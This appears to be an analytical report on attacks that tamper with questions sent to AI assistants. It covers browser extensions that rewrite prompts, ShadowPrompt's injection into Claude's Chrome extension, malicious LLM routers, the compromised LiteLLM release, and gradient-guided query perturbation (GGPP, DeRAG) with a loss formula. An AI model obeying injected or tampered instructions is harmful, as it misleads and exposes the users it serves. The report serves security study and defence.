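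Varonis describes its own tests and reports no attack on real users, although TechRepublic's headline, *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026), suggests that a theft took place. According to BeyondMachines, a security news site, Varonis reported the flaw to Microsoft on August 31, 2025, and Microsoft patched it on January 13, 2026. The flaw was therefore open for more than four months, and the lack of reported attacks is only weak evidence that nobody used it.

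Reprompt did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for companies. In June 2026, Varonis added a note about SearchLeak, a similar attack chain that also starts from a prompt inside a link but works against Copilot Enterprise Search. That product searches a company's own material with the employee's access, so it is a much closer match for the HR assistant. An outsider who could not log in would choose the query for a search that runs under an employee's name.

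### Extensions that can write in the prompt box

A browser represents a web page as a tree of elements called the Document Object Model (DOM), and the prompt box is one of those elements. In July 2025 Aviad Gispan of LayerX, a browser security company, described how an extension with scripting access to the DOM can read and change what the user has typed into the box. LayerX calls the technique Man-in-the-Prompt.

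LayerX built two demonstrations. In the first, an attacker-controlled server sends a question to a browser extension, which opens ChatGPT in a background tab, submits the question, sends the answer to an outside log and deletes the chat. The second uses the Gemini side panel in Google Workspace, which can search the user's email, documents, contacts and files that other people have shared with them. The extension could submit questions to the panel even when the panel was closed.

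Both demonstrations submit the attacker's own questions rather than altering the user's. LayerX lists altering the user's input as a possible abuse, and an extension that can write in the text box can certainly replace "parental" with "sick" before the user presses Enter.

LayerX also claims that any extension can do this "even without any special permissions", which seems to mean that it needs no permission beyond the common one for access to the page. An extension must have that access before it can run a script there. In Chrome, it normally gets access by listing the sites where it will run, and the browser warns the user at installation that the extension can read and change data on those sites. This is still worrying, because a grammar checker or a coupon finder may ask for the same access, and the user has no reason to connect it with her HR questions.

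LayerX reports that 99% of enterprise users have at least one browser extension and 53% have more than ten. These figures cover all extensions, so they measure how many people could be exposed rather than how many have a malicious extension. An attacker still has to get a malicious extension installed or take over one that is already there. Extensions usually update automatically, so one that was harmless when installed may later become malicious.

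SecurityWeek's *Browser Extensions Pose Serious Threat to Gen-AI Tools Handling Sensitive Data* reports that, according to LayerX, Google concluded this was not a software vulnerability. LayerX agreed that it didn't call for an entry in the public register of vulnerabilities. Many extensions are designed to read and change pages, and LayerX points to prompt managers in the Chrome store that openly read, store and write prompts. A patch is therefore unlikely to close this route without breaking those products.

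LayerX considers internal company tools, including RAG-based search assistants, especially exposed. An extension in an employee's browser works inside her session after she has logged in, so it can reach tools that companies often assume are safe because outsiders can't reach them over the network. The reasoning is sound, but LayerX supports this part with a hypothetical scenario, not a test on a company's system.

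### What others found about extensions

LayerX has an obvious interest in the subject, but academic researchers have studied it too. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025) examined extensions that were available to real users. One of them, Perplexity Search, changed a browser setting so that questions typed into the address bar went to the extension's own server. According to the study, that server recorded the question and then forwarded the browser to the real Perplexity site. The user got a genuine answer and had little reason to suspect a detour. Another extension did the same with ordinary web searches, which it passed on to Yahoo.

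The study documents the Perplexity extension recording queries in the wild, but not changing them. Unlike LayerX's mechanism, the extension never touches the prompt box. Instead, a server writes the question into the address to which it forwards the browser. The server's operator could put a different question there with hardly any extra work.

In its discussion of client-side changes, *Unvalidated Trust* also names malicious extensions and compromised code libraries that a website loads into its own pages. A compromised library doesn't require the user to install anything. The experiments behind this discussion were text-only conversations with models, so they support the point about what a server can't see but don't test an extension.

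*Beware EviLLM* (2026), the most recent of these works, considers a malicious browser plug-in that targets people who use a model to write code. The plug-in can change the user's prompt so that it asks for insecure code, or it can change the code that comes back. If it changes the prompt, it must keep the changed version from appearing later in the chat window, and any analysis it performs beforehand must not make the model seem slower.

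An attacker at a gateway doesn't have to hide the change in this way, because the employee's screen keeps her original wording. When an extension changes the text before the page sends it, the page may display the changed version, and the provider's server may save it in her chat history. The extension can also alter what her browser displays, but not what her phone displays. If the assistant keeps her history on the server and she opens the chat on her phone, she will see the question the server received. An extension that submits its own questions in the background avoids this problem by deleting the chat, as LayerX's did.

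A browser extension lets the attacker do more than pasted text or a prepared link does. Every time the employee uses the assistant, he can read the question, choose a change that fits it, and see the answer. He can also change only the questions that contain particular words. But he has to get the extension onto her machine and keep it there unnoticed.

### ShadowPrompt

In March 2026 Koi, a security company that sells tools for monitoring browser extensions, reported a flaw in a legitimate extension, Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. The extension has more than three million users and puts an assistant in the browser's sidebar that can read pages, run scripts on them and act for the user. Oren Yomtov of Koi found that any website could send this assistant prompts that arrived "as if the user wrote them" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026).

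The attack, which Koi named ShadowPrompt, combined two flaws. The extension accepted prompts from any address ending in claude.ai, through a function Anthropic had built to demonstrate the product to new users. One such address hosted a CAPTCHA, a test for telling people from bots, supplied by Arkose Labs. An old version was still online and had a cross-site scripting flaw, which let outsiders make it run their own scripts.

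An attacker's page could load the old CAPTCHA component in an invisible frame and make it run such a script. The script then sent a prompt to the extension, which checked that the sender's address ended in claude.ai and passed the prompt to Claude as a request from the user. The check identified the site that sent the message, but it couldn't establish that the user had written it, because the site also hosted another company's code.

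The victim only had to visit the page. She didn't have to click anything, and the browser showed no permission request. According to Koi, the attacker could read her Google Drive, export her conversations with Claude or send email in her name. Koi's demonstration video shows an attacker stealing access to a Google account. Because Claude can operate web pages, an injected prompt could in principle also have made it open the HR assistant and ask a question there. Koi writes that the victim sees nothing. That is true of the invisible frame, but the prompt went into Claude's sidebar, so a user who had the sidebar open might have noticed a request she hadn't made.

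As with Reprompt, the published evidence is a demonstration. The Hacker News writes that the flaw "could have been exploited", and neither it nor Koi reports a real victim.

Koi reported the problem to Anthropic on December 26, 2025, and Anthropic confirmed it the next day. On January 15, 2026, Anthropic released a version of the extension that accepts such messages only from the exact address claude.ai. It closed the report on January 27 but reopened it two days later, because people with older versions of the extension were still at risk while the faulty CAPTCHA stayed online. Koi then contacted Arkose Labs, which fixed the component on February 19, so this form of the attack no longer works, even against extensions that were never updated.

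## Proxies, gateways and other software on the path

ShadowPrompt worked only if the victim opened a web page, but an attacker who controls a program further along the path needs nothing from the victim. He may run the program himself, as the operator of a cheap reseller does, or break into someone else's. He may also plant malicious code in a software package gateway operators install, log in with a stolen administrator password, or change a setting so that the traffic goes to his own server.

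A gateway in front of the HR assistant handles the employee's question before retrieval, while a router between the assistant and its model usually comes too late to affect the search, unless the model writes the searches. But such a router can sometimes affect the search even when the assistant runs its own. Suppose the company sends all its model traffic through one router. When the employee types "And if we adopt?", the assistant might use the router to request a complete version of the question from a model, then the matching list of numbers from an embedding model, and, after the search, the answer from a model. An attacker in the router could change the text in either of the first two requests, so that the assistant fetches the sick leave policy while the answering model still receives the question about adoption. A change to the embedding request would be especially hard to notice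 because the assistant gets back only numbers. If the company computes embeddings on its own machines and uses no rewriter, only the request for the answer passes through the router, and the attacker can't change the search.

### Resellers and the test of 428 routers

Developers use routers to save money, get around regional restrictions, and switch to another model when one fails. *The Cost of Proxies* (2026), a commentary on the study by Liu and colleagues, describes a Chinese market with thousands of anonymous sellers, some of whom have more than 30,000 repeat purchases on the shopping site Taobao.

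Some relays run on stolen accounts. Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys* covers criminals who collect other people's API keys and provide access to them through a proxy. One such proxy used 55 keys for DeepSeek's models alone. Its customers may want cheap access or a way around a national ban on ChatGPT, and they send their questions to the criminals who run it.

For *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 paid routers from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from shops hosted on Shopify. They collected another 400 free routers from public communities. For each router, the researchers opened an account and connected a coding agent inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that contains any damage. The agent worked on programming tasks and executed every tool call that came back, while the sandbox monitored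 for changed files, unexpected processes and connections to outside addresses. A separate analysis agent then reviewed the suspicious runs. The researchers counted a router as injecting code only if it had replaced a command or software package with one that an attacker controlled.

Nine routers did this, one paid and eight free. Two of the free ones hid it. One started only after 50 requests. The other did it only when the agent was running commands without asking its user ("YOLO mode") and the project was written in Rust or Go. Ten test requests about a Python project would not have exposed either router.

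The researchers also sent decoy credentials, known as canaries, through the routers so that any later use of one would reveal a leak. Amazon Web Services (AWS) keys sent through 17 of the free routers were later used, and someone drained a cryptocurrency wallet holding less than $50 after its private key was sent through another free router. *The Cost of Proxies* notes that the thief may not have been the operator of the router under test, since a request may travel through several relays and any of them could have leaked the key.

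The study sampled routers from the part of the market where trouble was most likely. It left out company gateways, invitation-only services and well-known routers such as OpenRouter. The paid group is also too small to show whether paid routers are safer than free ones, 2% of which injected code. One of the 28 paid routers did so, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 18% for the true share.

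The attacks the study found were on coding agents. A router that can change a shell command can also change the search query in a tool call, but the researchers' definition of an attack covered only commands and packages. They would not have counted a router quietly changing a search for "parental leave policy" to one for "sick leave policy".

Liu and colleagues also tested whether agent programs would detect an altered reply. They built a malicious proxy and sent 1,000 requests per type of attack through each of four agent programs, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. None of the four verified that the reply matched what the model had written. Altered commands arrived in a valid format every time, and swapped packages did 99.6% of the time. These figures don't measure how often an attack would succeed, because a permission prompt or a sandbox could still have stopped the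 resulting action.

### Chains of routers

A router often forwards requests to another router. Liu and colleagues give the example of a developer who buys access from a Taobao reseller. The reseller gets its keys from a larger aggregator, which sends the traffic through OpenRouter. OpenRouter then passes it to the company that runs the model. All four can read and change the text, but the developer chose only the reseller and can't see the other three.

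If the aggregator changed "parental" to "sick", OpenRouter would pass on the question about sick leave unchanged, and the model host would answer it. Neither has the original to compare it with. An auditor inspecting the reseller's servers would also find nothing wrong with the outgoing question.

Two further experiments by Liu and colleagues show how a route that looks honest can come under the control of someone users shouldn't trust. In one, the researchers deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups where router operators trade access. Other people used it to generate 100 million tokens with GPT-5.4, and their traffic included more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The researchers couldn't always tell whether the key had been picked up by a router operator, an unrelated person or a relay further along. In every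 case, the users were sending their work through an account whose owner could see it.

In the other experiment, the researchers set up decoy relays, some with known weaknesses on 20 domains and others with weak passwords on 20 internet addresses. The decoys drew more than 40,000 unauthorized access attempts from 147 addresses. Some of that was probably routine scanning, but strangers also built the decoys into working relay chains, which then carried about 2 billion tokens and 13 gigabytes of readable prompts and replies. The researchers saw 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines, with 99 credentials in them. In 401 of the sessions, the agent was already running commands without asking for approval.

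The people in those sessions had no dealings with the researchers and probably never knew the decoys existed. Anyone who runs such a relay can change a question as easily as read it. The decoys therefore show that a relay operator can get access to questions on a fairly large scale, although the researchers kept only summary data and altered nothing for the users.

### Three defences on the client's side

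Liu and colleagues tested three measures a user can take without help from the model provider. A policy gate blocks commands that fetch from unlisted domains or install unlisted packages. Anomaly screening scores each returned tool call for suspicious features, such as risky shell patterns. A transparency log keeps a local record of requests and replies, at about 1.26 kilobytes per entry, so that a victim can later work out what a bad router touched, but it does not prevent attacks.

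| Defence | Altered command | Swapped package | Attack behind a trigger | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | 100% blocked | 100% blocked | Not measured | 1.0% |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% flagged | 50.0% flagged | 50.9% flagged | 6.7% |
| Transparency log | Recorded only | Recorded only | Recorded only | None |

These results come from synthetic examples that the researchers generated. For the gate, they used 1,000 harmless commands and 500 of each main type of attack. They then tested the gate against an attacker who knew about it and either put his code on an approved domain or placed a script on the machine beforehand for a harmless-looking command to run. He got past it every time. Without its list of approved packages, the gate would also miss a router that swaps one package for a similarly named one on the same trusted site.

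The screening results depend heavily on how many false alarms a user will tolerate. With the false-alarm rate capped at 1%, screening caught 43.5% of altered commands and almost none of the swapped packages.

All this concerns harmful commands, and a tampered question usually produces none. If a router changes the employee's question about parental leave into one about sick leave, the HR agent makes an ordinary search of the company's documents. It contacts no strange domain and installs nothing, so the gate lets it through and the screening finds nothing suspicious to score. The log is a little more useful because it would hold her original question next to a tool call that searches for sick leave, and a person reading both might notice the mismatch. But if the assistant runs its search before contacting the router, there is no tool call to read, and the log contains her real question followed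 by a wrong answer.

Xie and colleagues try to constrain the router rather than check its output. Their system, AEGIS, runs the router in hardware that isolates it from its operator and lets a client verify which code is running. They report that AEGIS blocks all four attacks in Liu and colleagues' classification. It would protect only the part of the route that runs in such hardware, and the buyer in the Taobao example controls none of the later relays.

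### The poisoned LiteLLM release

Companies that run LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, on their own servers don't have to trust an anonymous reseller, but they still have to trust the software. On March 24, 2026, someone published two malicious versions of it, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public index from which most Python developers install packages. Schaumann's *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (2026), a notice to a security mailing list, describes code that stole credentials and installed a backdoor. FutureSearch, the company that first reported the release to PyPI, adds in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the malicious code spread to Kubernetes clusters, groups of servers that run a company's applications.

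According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the compromised LiteLLM packages went live at 10:39 UTC and stayed up for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026) gives the same starting time but puts the quarantine at 13:38 UTC, almost three hours after the packages went live. A company that installed LiteLLM at noon UTC that day would fall outside the first window but inside the second, so checking the installed version would be safer than relying on either time.

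LiteLLM believes that the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that attackers had already compromised and that LiteLLM ran automatically when building its software. Prompt Security's *When AI Agents Become the Supply Chain* likewise traces the malicious versions to publishing credentials that the Trivy compromise exposed. Liu and colleagues' paper instead attributes the attack to dependency confusion, in which a build system fetches an attacker's public package because it has the same name as a private one. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* (2026) and *The Cost of Proxies* give the same cause, but both articles are about that paper and may have repeated its claim.

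The Trivy explanation fits the facts better. Attackers published the malicious code as new versions of LiteLLM's own package, which requires the project's credentials. Dependency confusion would more naturally have introduced a different package. However, LiteLLM presents its account as a belief, not a finding, and Schaumann writes only that Trivy was "apparently" the way in.

The effect was smaller than some accounts suggest. According to LiteLLM's statement, customers who ran its official Docker image were safe, because that image installs fixed versions of its components and didn't use the compromised packages. This contradicts *The Cost of Proxies*, which claims that every deployment was exposed and mentions more than 240 million downloads from Docker Hub, a service that distributes ready-to-run copies of software. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) adds that the project's staff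 checked the last 20 versions by hand and found no sign of earlier tampering. An outside firm, Veria Labs, reviewed that result. Prompt Security, which sells protection for AI systems and has no obvious reason to play the incident down, describes the damage as some leaked API keys.

Liu and colleagues reasonably treat the incident as an example of what a malicious router could do on a large scale, since code inside the gateway can change anything that passes through. The published accounts describe credential theft and a backdoor, but no altered questions or replies. The same backdoor in the HR assistant's gateway would put an attacker after retrieval, or both before and after it if the gateway also carried the rewriting and embedding calls.

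### Break-ins and administrator access

Attackers can also break into a gateway directly, without poisoning a package. Help Net Security's *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (2026) describes a campaign that has been running since April 2026. Black Lotus Labs, the research team at the network company Lumen, found that most of the 3,400 victims appeared to run vulnerable versions of AI software such as LiteLLM and Ollama, a program for running models on your own hardware. Hundreds of others ran a PDF converter or a code-hosting tool, so the figure is not a count of hijacked gateways.

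The attackers probably got into LiteLLM through a function for testing connections, which would run a command supplied by the caller without checking whether the caller was an administrator. Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* (2026) notes that a fix had been available since April. The attackers used the servers to mine cryptocurrency and look for more victims. Their malware also includes a remote shell that lets them run any command. On a LiteLLM server, that would be enough to read and rewrite employees' questions, but Black Lotus Labs reports no sign that they did so and thinks they wanted money.

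An attacker with a stolen administrator login may not need malware. Gateways commonly let administrators attach code that edits each request before it goes out, for instance to remove personal data or block certain topics. The attacker could use the same feature to replace "parental" with "sick" in every question from one department. The change could look like another company policy in the gateway's configuration. It would survive a restart, and often a software update, since updates usually don't change the configuration.

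Thieves have opportunities to obtain such access to gateways, though how often they succeed is unclear. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* lists eleven LiteLLM flaws that entered a public database for Python packages on October 1, 2026. Most had been public since June. The eleven include weaknesses in how the gateway handled administrators' keys and expired sessions, and two authentication flaws in versions before 1.84.0. Most of the descriptions are brief and partly inconsistent, so they are a better basis for deciding to upgrade than for concluding what an attacker could do with each flaw.

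### Settings that send the traffic elsewhere

An application sends its model requests to an address stored in a setting, usually called the base URL. Anyone who can change that address can intercept the requests without changing the application's code or breaking any encryption. The application opens a properly secured connection to the attacker's server, which forwards the request to the real provider and returns the provider's answer.

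The Hacker News' *LangSmith Bug Could Expose OpenAI Keys and User Data via Malicious Agents* (2025) describes a way to get users to adopt such a setting themselves. LangSmith, a platform for building and testing model applications, has a public hub where people share agents. Researchers at Noma Security found that an attacker could upload an agent with his own server set as its model provider. When another user tried the agent, her prompts, uploaded documents and API keys would go through that server. If she copied the agent into her company's workspace, the setting would be copied too, and the attacker would keep receiving the traffic.

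Noma reported the flaw on October 29, 2024, and LangChain, the company behind LangSmith, fixed it on November 6. LangSmith now also warns users who copy an agent that has a custom proxy. Noma described interception, not rewriting, and The Hacker News names no victim. A server in that position could also alter questions, and if the agent searches documents, the change would happen before retrieval.

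A more recent LiteLLM flaw also redirects traffic, but it is much less useful for tampering. Until a fix came out on August 9, 2026, any user with a valid login could put his own server's address into certain fields of a request, and LiteLLM would send the request there along with the company's secret key for the model provider. The flaw lay in how the gateway checked the contents of a request, so it seems to affect only the attacker's own requests. He could steal the key this way, but he couldn't change the employee's question about leave.

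Prompt Security points out that administrator settings in software like LiteLLM determine which model addresses an organization's agents use, so someone who changed them could redirect all the agents at once. The company considers this a possible next step after the March incident and cites no case of it happening.

Redirection leaves evidence that a dishonest reseller doesn't. The false address has to appear in a configuration somewhere, and an administrator can compare it with the address the company meant to use. But this check covers only the company's own settings, so it can't reveal where the provider sends the request next.

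### Two million decoys

HD Moore, chief research officer at the industrial security company Dragos, wanted to learn where requests go after they leave the customer. From July to November 2026, his team sent nearly two million test prompts to AI services. According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, a summary of an Ars Technica report, each prompt contained secrets, such as web addresses, login details or links to private files, and each secret went to only one provider in one request. If somebody later opened a link or tried a login, Moore could tell which prompt it came from.

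Dragos published the results on November 19. At least three companies that host models showed signs of a break-in. Strangers had taken a couple of hundred AWS keys and tested some of them within hours. They looked for stored files and more secrets, and made tens of thousands of requests to AWS. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports Dragos's conclusion that the intruders almost certainly copied real customers' prompts too, because the test prompts travelled alongside them.

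The stolen requests included some that the hosting company had rejected before any model processed them, so Moore infers that someone copied the text where it entered the company's systems. Someone able to alter text at that point could change what the model received, which would be impossible with access only to stored logs. But copying traffic requires less control than altering it, and Moore does not claim that the intruders could alter it.

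Resellers leaked prompts as well. Moore sent identical requests for the same model through different sellers on a marketplace and noted which routes led to use of the decoys. The platform's ordinary logging features let several sellers read and keep customers' prompts without breaking any rule the software enforced. Such a seller is much like the Taobao reseller in Liu and colleagues' study, even if the customer believes she is dealing with a reputable marketplace.

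Many customers had asked for Zero Data Retention, a setting that is supposed to stop a provider from storing prompts and replies. Moore recorded visits to his secret addresses from the systems of a Chinese AI laboratory for more than half of the requests sent to its models, and for about two-thirds of those marked as private. Requests sent through some American hosting companies that had resold the laboratory's models led to the same visits. A visit within seconds could come from an automatic scan of links, which needn't involve storage. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* (2026) reports that someone in China opened one link 24 days after Moore had sent it, which an immediate scan can't explain.

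Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* reports that the study's researchers also reconstructed about 2,000 routes by studying error messages and the systems that fetched images from the prompts. Hundreds of the routes included a system they couldn't identify. So chains like the four-relay one in Liu and colleagues' example don't seem to be limited to the Chinese grey market.

### OpenRouter's response

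OpenRouter, through which Dragos had sent test prompts, said nobody had broken into its systems and that the leaks were at hosting companies further along the path. It removed three of those companies, notified customers who might be affected, and withdrew the Zero Data Retention label from 125 model endpoints, some as a precaution. It will also permanently use decoys like Moore's to check where its suppliers send requests.

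Press accounts differ on which three companies OpenRouter removed. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* names Together AI, Phala and Novita, citing OpenRouter's statement and the news site BleepingComputer. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* writes that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos had named them, and that the three companies' disclosures weren't tied to the removals. The magazine may have published its article before OpenRouter gave the names. The disclosures describe three quite different failures.

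Together AI reported that an AI coding agent had exposed a credential on GitHub, and that someone used it to download stored samples of prompts from June and July. That person could read old questions but, on this account, couldn't change new ones. Phala reported that an attacker had compromised a server handling live requests for a DeepSeek model on October 21 and 22, and possibly until November 8. The attacker might have been able to alter those requests, depending on how much of the server he controlled. Novita reported that a configuration error, not an attacker, had sent some requests for a MiniMax model to MiniMax's own service from May 28 to November 11. For more than five months, some customers' questions went to a company they hadn't chosen, just as they would have if an attacker had changed the destination address.

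A fourth company, Atlas Cloud, withdrew its models voluntarily while it carried out security tests.

When an HR assistant searches first and then calls a hosted model, all these leaks happen after retrieval. They can still be worse than a leak of the question alone, because the prompt also contains the retrieved passages. An intruder at the hosting company would see the parental leave policy, and might see a salary table if an employee asked a different question.

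### No confirmed case of a rewritten question

Intermediaries have read users' questions and rewritten the replies, but none of the incidents and studies described here confirms that one rewrote a user's question in real use. The closest evidence is the extra input tokens that Wu and colleagues found at five relays, which could be due to added text or inflated billing.

This absence is weaker evidence than it may seem, because neither of the two large studies could have found such a case. Liu and colleagues looked at the commands that came back to the client, not at what a router had sent to the model. Moore's decoys reveal that someone read a prompt, but a relay could have changed the rest of the prompt without triggering them. A stolen key or an altered command is also worth more than a misleading question to an attacker who wants money. The most attractive target for query tampering is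 probably an assistant with access to confidential files, and a company that discovered such an attack would have little reason to announce it.

To detect a rewritten question, someone has to compare the text the client sent with the text the provider received. A company that runs its own gateway can do this by logging both texts, as long as the attacker can't edit the logs. It is harder with a reseller, because the customer can't see what the provider received. One possible method is based on Liu and colleagues' leaked key, since the owner of such a key can see requests that other people make with it. A researcher could leak a key, buy access from resellers who might have picked it up, and look for his own questions among the requests that arrive. This would work only for resellers who used that key, and it could still miss a relay that changes one question in a thousand.

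## What control of the query alone can do

Suppose an attacker can tamper with an employee's query, but every document in the corpus is genuine. He can't plant a forged leave policy or edit the real one. By changing the text of the question, he can still steer the search towards other passages, give the model instructions, add a false premise, or use the employee's permissions to reach documents and tools that he can't reach himself.

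| Effect | The question after tampering | Result | What the attacker depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering retrieval | "How many days of sick leave do I get?" | A correct answer from the wrong policy | A genuine passage that misleads the employee when she takes it as her answer |
| Instructing the model | Her question, plus an order to give a wrong number | A false answer, even with the right policy in the prompt | A model that obeys |
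| Adding a false premise | "The company has cut parental leave to ten days. How many days of parental leave do I get?" | "Ten days" | A model that trusts the question more than the policy |
| Using her permissions | "Summarize the reorganization plan." | A correct summary of a confidential document | Her access rights, and a way to see the answer |

A better-trained model might refuse the order or correct the false premise. Training the answering model helps much less against the other two effects, because the model receives an ordinary question and answers it properly.

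One addition to a query can change both which documents the system retrieves and which question it answers. Wang and colleagues designed the suffix in PIDP-Attack, which also relies on planted documents, to do both. The suffix contains a question of the attacker's choice, which pulls the search towards a new topic ("retrieval steering"), and an order to answer that question instead of the user's ("instruction steering").

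### How added text can reverse a ranking

An invented example shows how steering works. Each text has an embedding with two entries, the first for how much it concerns parental leave and the second for how much it concerns parking. The employee's question has the embedding (1, 0). Each document's score is the dot product of its embedding and the question's, which is the a · b part of the cosine formula and which some retrievers use on its own. The parental leave policy, at (0.9, 0.1), scores 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.90. The parking rules, at (0.1, 0.95), score 0.10.

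The attacker then adds a sentence about parking, which moves the query to (0.5, 0.85). The leave policy now scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.535, and the parking rules score 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.858.

| Passage | Score for the original query (1, 0) | Score for the changed query (0.5, 0.85) |
|---|---|---|
| Parental leave policy (on topic) | 0.90 | 0.535 |
| Parking rules (off topic) | 0.10 | 0.858 |

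Cosine similarity also reverses the order, with the two scores changing from 0.99 and 0.10 to 0.60 and 0.91. The order flips once the query's second entry exceeds about 94% of its first, so the attacker can succeed by giving parking roughly equal weight, without removing parental leave from the question.

Whether the flip does any damage depends on k, the number of passages the system keeps. If k = 1, the model never receives the leave policy. If k = 2, it receives both passages and can ignore the parking rules. If k = 7, as in the course assistant described earlier, the attacker has to rank seven other passages above the leave policy to exclude it.

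### Real encoders do not simply average

Encoders, the models that compute embeddings, combine the question and the added text in a changed query less predictably than an average weighted by length would.

*Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (Lee, Goel and Ramchandran, 2024) approximated document embeddings as weighted sums of their sentences' embeddings. The best weights explained 87.6% of the variance on average. But fitting those weights required the document's true embedding, so an attacker couldn't expect to predict an embedding that well in advance.

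The weights also tended to fall from the beginning of a document to the end, even after the researchers shuffled the sentences. In another test, they inserted meaningless placeholder text a fifth as long as the document. For encoders that mark word positions with a common method, rotary embeddings, similarity to the original fell to 0.819 when the text was inserted at the start, but only to 0.968 when it was inserted at the end. For encoders that use a different method, ALiBi, similarity hardly changed in either case. All of these tests used documents, so the effect on a one-line question could be larger or smaller.

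The meaning of a phrase isn't always the sum of its words' meanings, either. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* that a hot dog isn't a dog that is hot. They found that sentence embeddings correlate with the concepts in a sentence well beyond chance, but that adding up the parts sometimes fails.

A change to the query can therefore have an effect out of proportion to its length or meaning. *EmoRAG* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added emoticons made of punctuation marks to queries, which worsened the results on four ordinary document collections with nothing planted in them. The near-100% success rates it reports required planted texts containing the same emoticon. In those experiments, an emoticon at the start of the query had a strong effect and one at the end had almost none. The paper suggests this is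 because a token added at the start shifts the position of everything after it.

Even accidental changes to a query harm search results. *Tracing Query Expansion Effects through Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) reports that perturbations such as typos lowered nDCG@10 by about 5 to 9 points on four benchmarks. This measure of search quality scores the first ten results and gives more credit for relevant documents near the top.

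Typos and emoticons push the right passage down, but they don't let the attacker choose what replaces it. That takes a more deliberate method.

### A prefix that fetches a chosen passage

*Prompt Perturbation in Retrieval-Augmented Generation based Large Language Models* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration of such a method, Gradient Guided Prompt Perturbation (GGPP). GGPP searches for a short prefix that brings a target passage into the top-k results and pushes the correct passage out. In one example, the retriever can choose between genuine entries on two Nobel laureates, the chemist Richard R. Ernst and Ernst Otto Fischer. The user asks why Richard R. Ernst won the prize, but a prefix that is little more than Fischer's name makes the retriever return Fischer's entry instead.

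To find a starting point, GGPP hides one token of the target passage at a time and measures how far the passage's embedding moves. The tokens that matter most become the first draft of the prefix. GGPP then tries to improve the draft by swapping tokens. It uses the encoder's gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the output, to pick promising replacements, and it keeps a swap if it lowers this loss:

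L = 1 − cos(e′, M(a‖u)) + λ cos(e, M(a‖u))

Here u is the question, a is the prefix, a‖u is the two joined, and M is the encoder. The embeddings of the target passage and the correct passage are e′ and e. The loss L falls as the query moves toward the target passage and away from the correct one, and λ, normally 1, sets how much moving away from the correct passage counts. In the parking example, L falls from 1.89 to 0.69. Hu and colleagues used this formula for one of their four encoders and a similar one based on squared distances for the other three.

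The attacker needs an encoder whose gradients he can compute, plus the text of the correct passage and the target passage. He doesn't need the rest of the corpus, so the researchers consider the attack practical. But he has to know each question and run a new optimization for it, so GGPP doesn't suit someone who adds the same text to every question without reading it. A former employee with copies of both leave policies could prepare prefixes for common HR questions in advance if the company uses an encoder that anyone can download.

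Hu and colleagues tested GGPP on four collections of 1,000 entries each, using only questions for which the encoder had found the correct passage without a prefix. The prefix was ten tokens long for SFR-Embedding-Mistral and five for the other encoders. The table gives the share of attempts in which the target passage ranked first, then the share in which it ranked in the top ten.

| Encoder | Film actors | Basketball players | Books | Nobel laureates |
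|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 68.4% / 88.6% | 31.3% / 59.6% | 43.3% / 63.8% | 60.2% / 77.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 30.6% / 41.6% | 11.3% / 29.6% | 38.1% / 58.8% | 28.8% / 50.0% |
| Qwen-7B | 29.8% / 45.7% | 25.5% / 52.6% | 25.3% / 61.8% | 29.6% / 65.0% |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | 22.5% / 22.5% | 28.5% / 28.9% | 18.7% / 19.8% | 71.6% / 71.6% |

The SFR row is the most relevant to a real system. The other three encoders are general language models that Hu and colleagues used to produce embeddings, and they weren't very good at it. GPT-J put the correct film entry in the top ten for only 51.5% of the original questions, while SFR, which was built for retrieval, put the correct entry there for 97% to 100% across the four collections. Against SFR, GGPP got its target into the top ten in fewer than 30% of attempts on three collections but in 71.6% on the Nobel laureates. The entries within a collection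 follow the same sentence pattern and differ mainly in names, dates and achievements, which probably makes it easier to shift retrieval from one entry to another than it would be among a company's HR documents.

GGPP can achieve higher rates than these. With Mistral-7B on the film entries, lowering λ to 0.5 raised the top-1 rate from 30.6% to 40.1%. But all these rates count retrieved passages, not wrong answers. A model given a passage about Fischer for a question about Ernst may detect that the names don't match.

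Hu and colleagues also tested answers in a separate experiment without retrieval, asking models directly about the occupations of 300 celebrities. Adding a sentence that invited the model to ignore irrelevant information made little difference for GPT-J and Qwen but clearly reduced the attack's success against Mistral. Optimizing the attack with that sentence included weakened this protection. In a retrieval system, such a sentence also couldn't bring back a passage that the retriever had already dropped.

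### The same attack without gradients

*DeRAG* (Wang and Yu, 2025) removed the need for gradients. The method starts with random short suffixes, combines them into new ones, and keeps those that move the target passage up the ranking. It took hundreds to thousands of trial steps per question. Wang and Yu call this a black-box attack because the attacker doesn't look inside the encoder. However, he still needs similarity scores from it, and the HR assistant's chat window doesn't display any.

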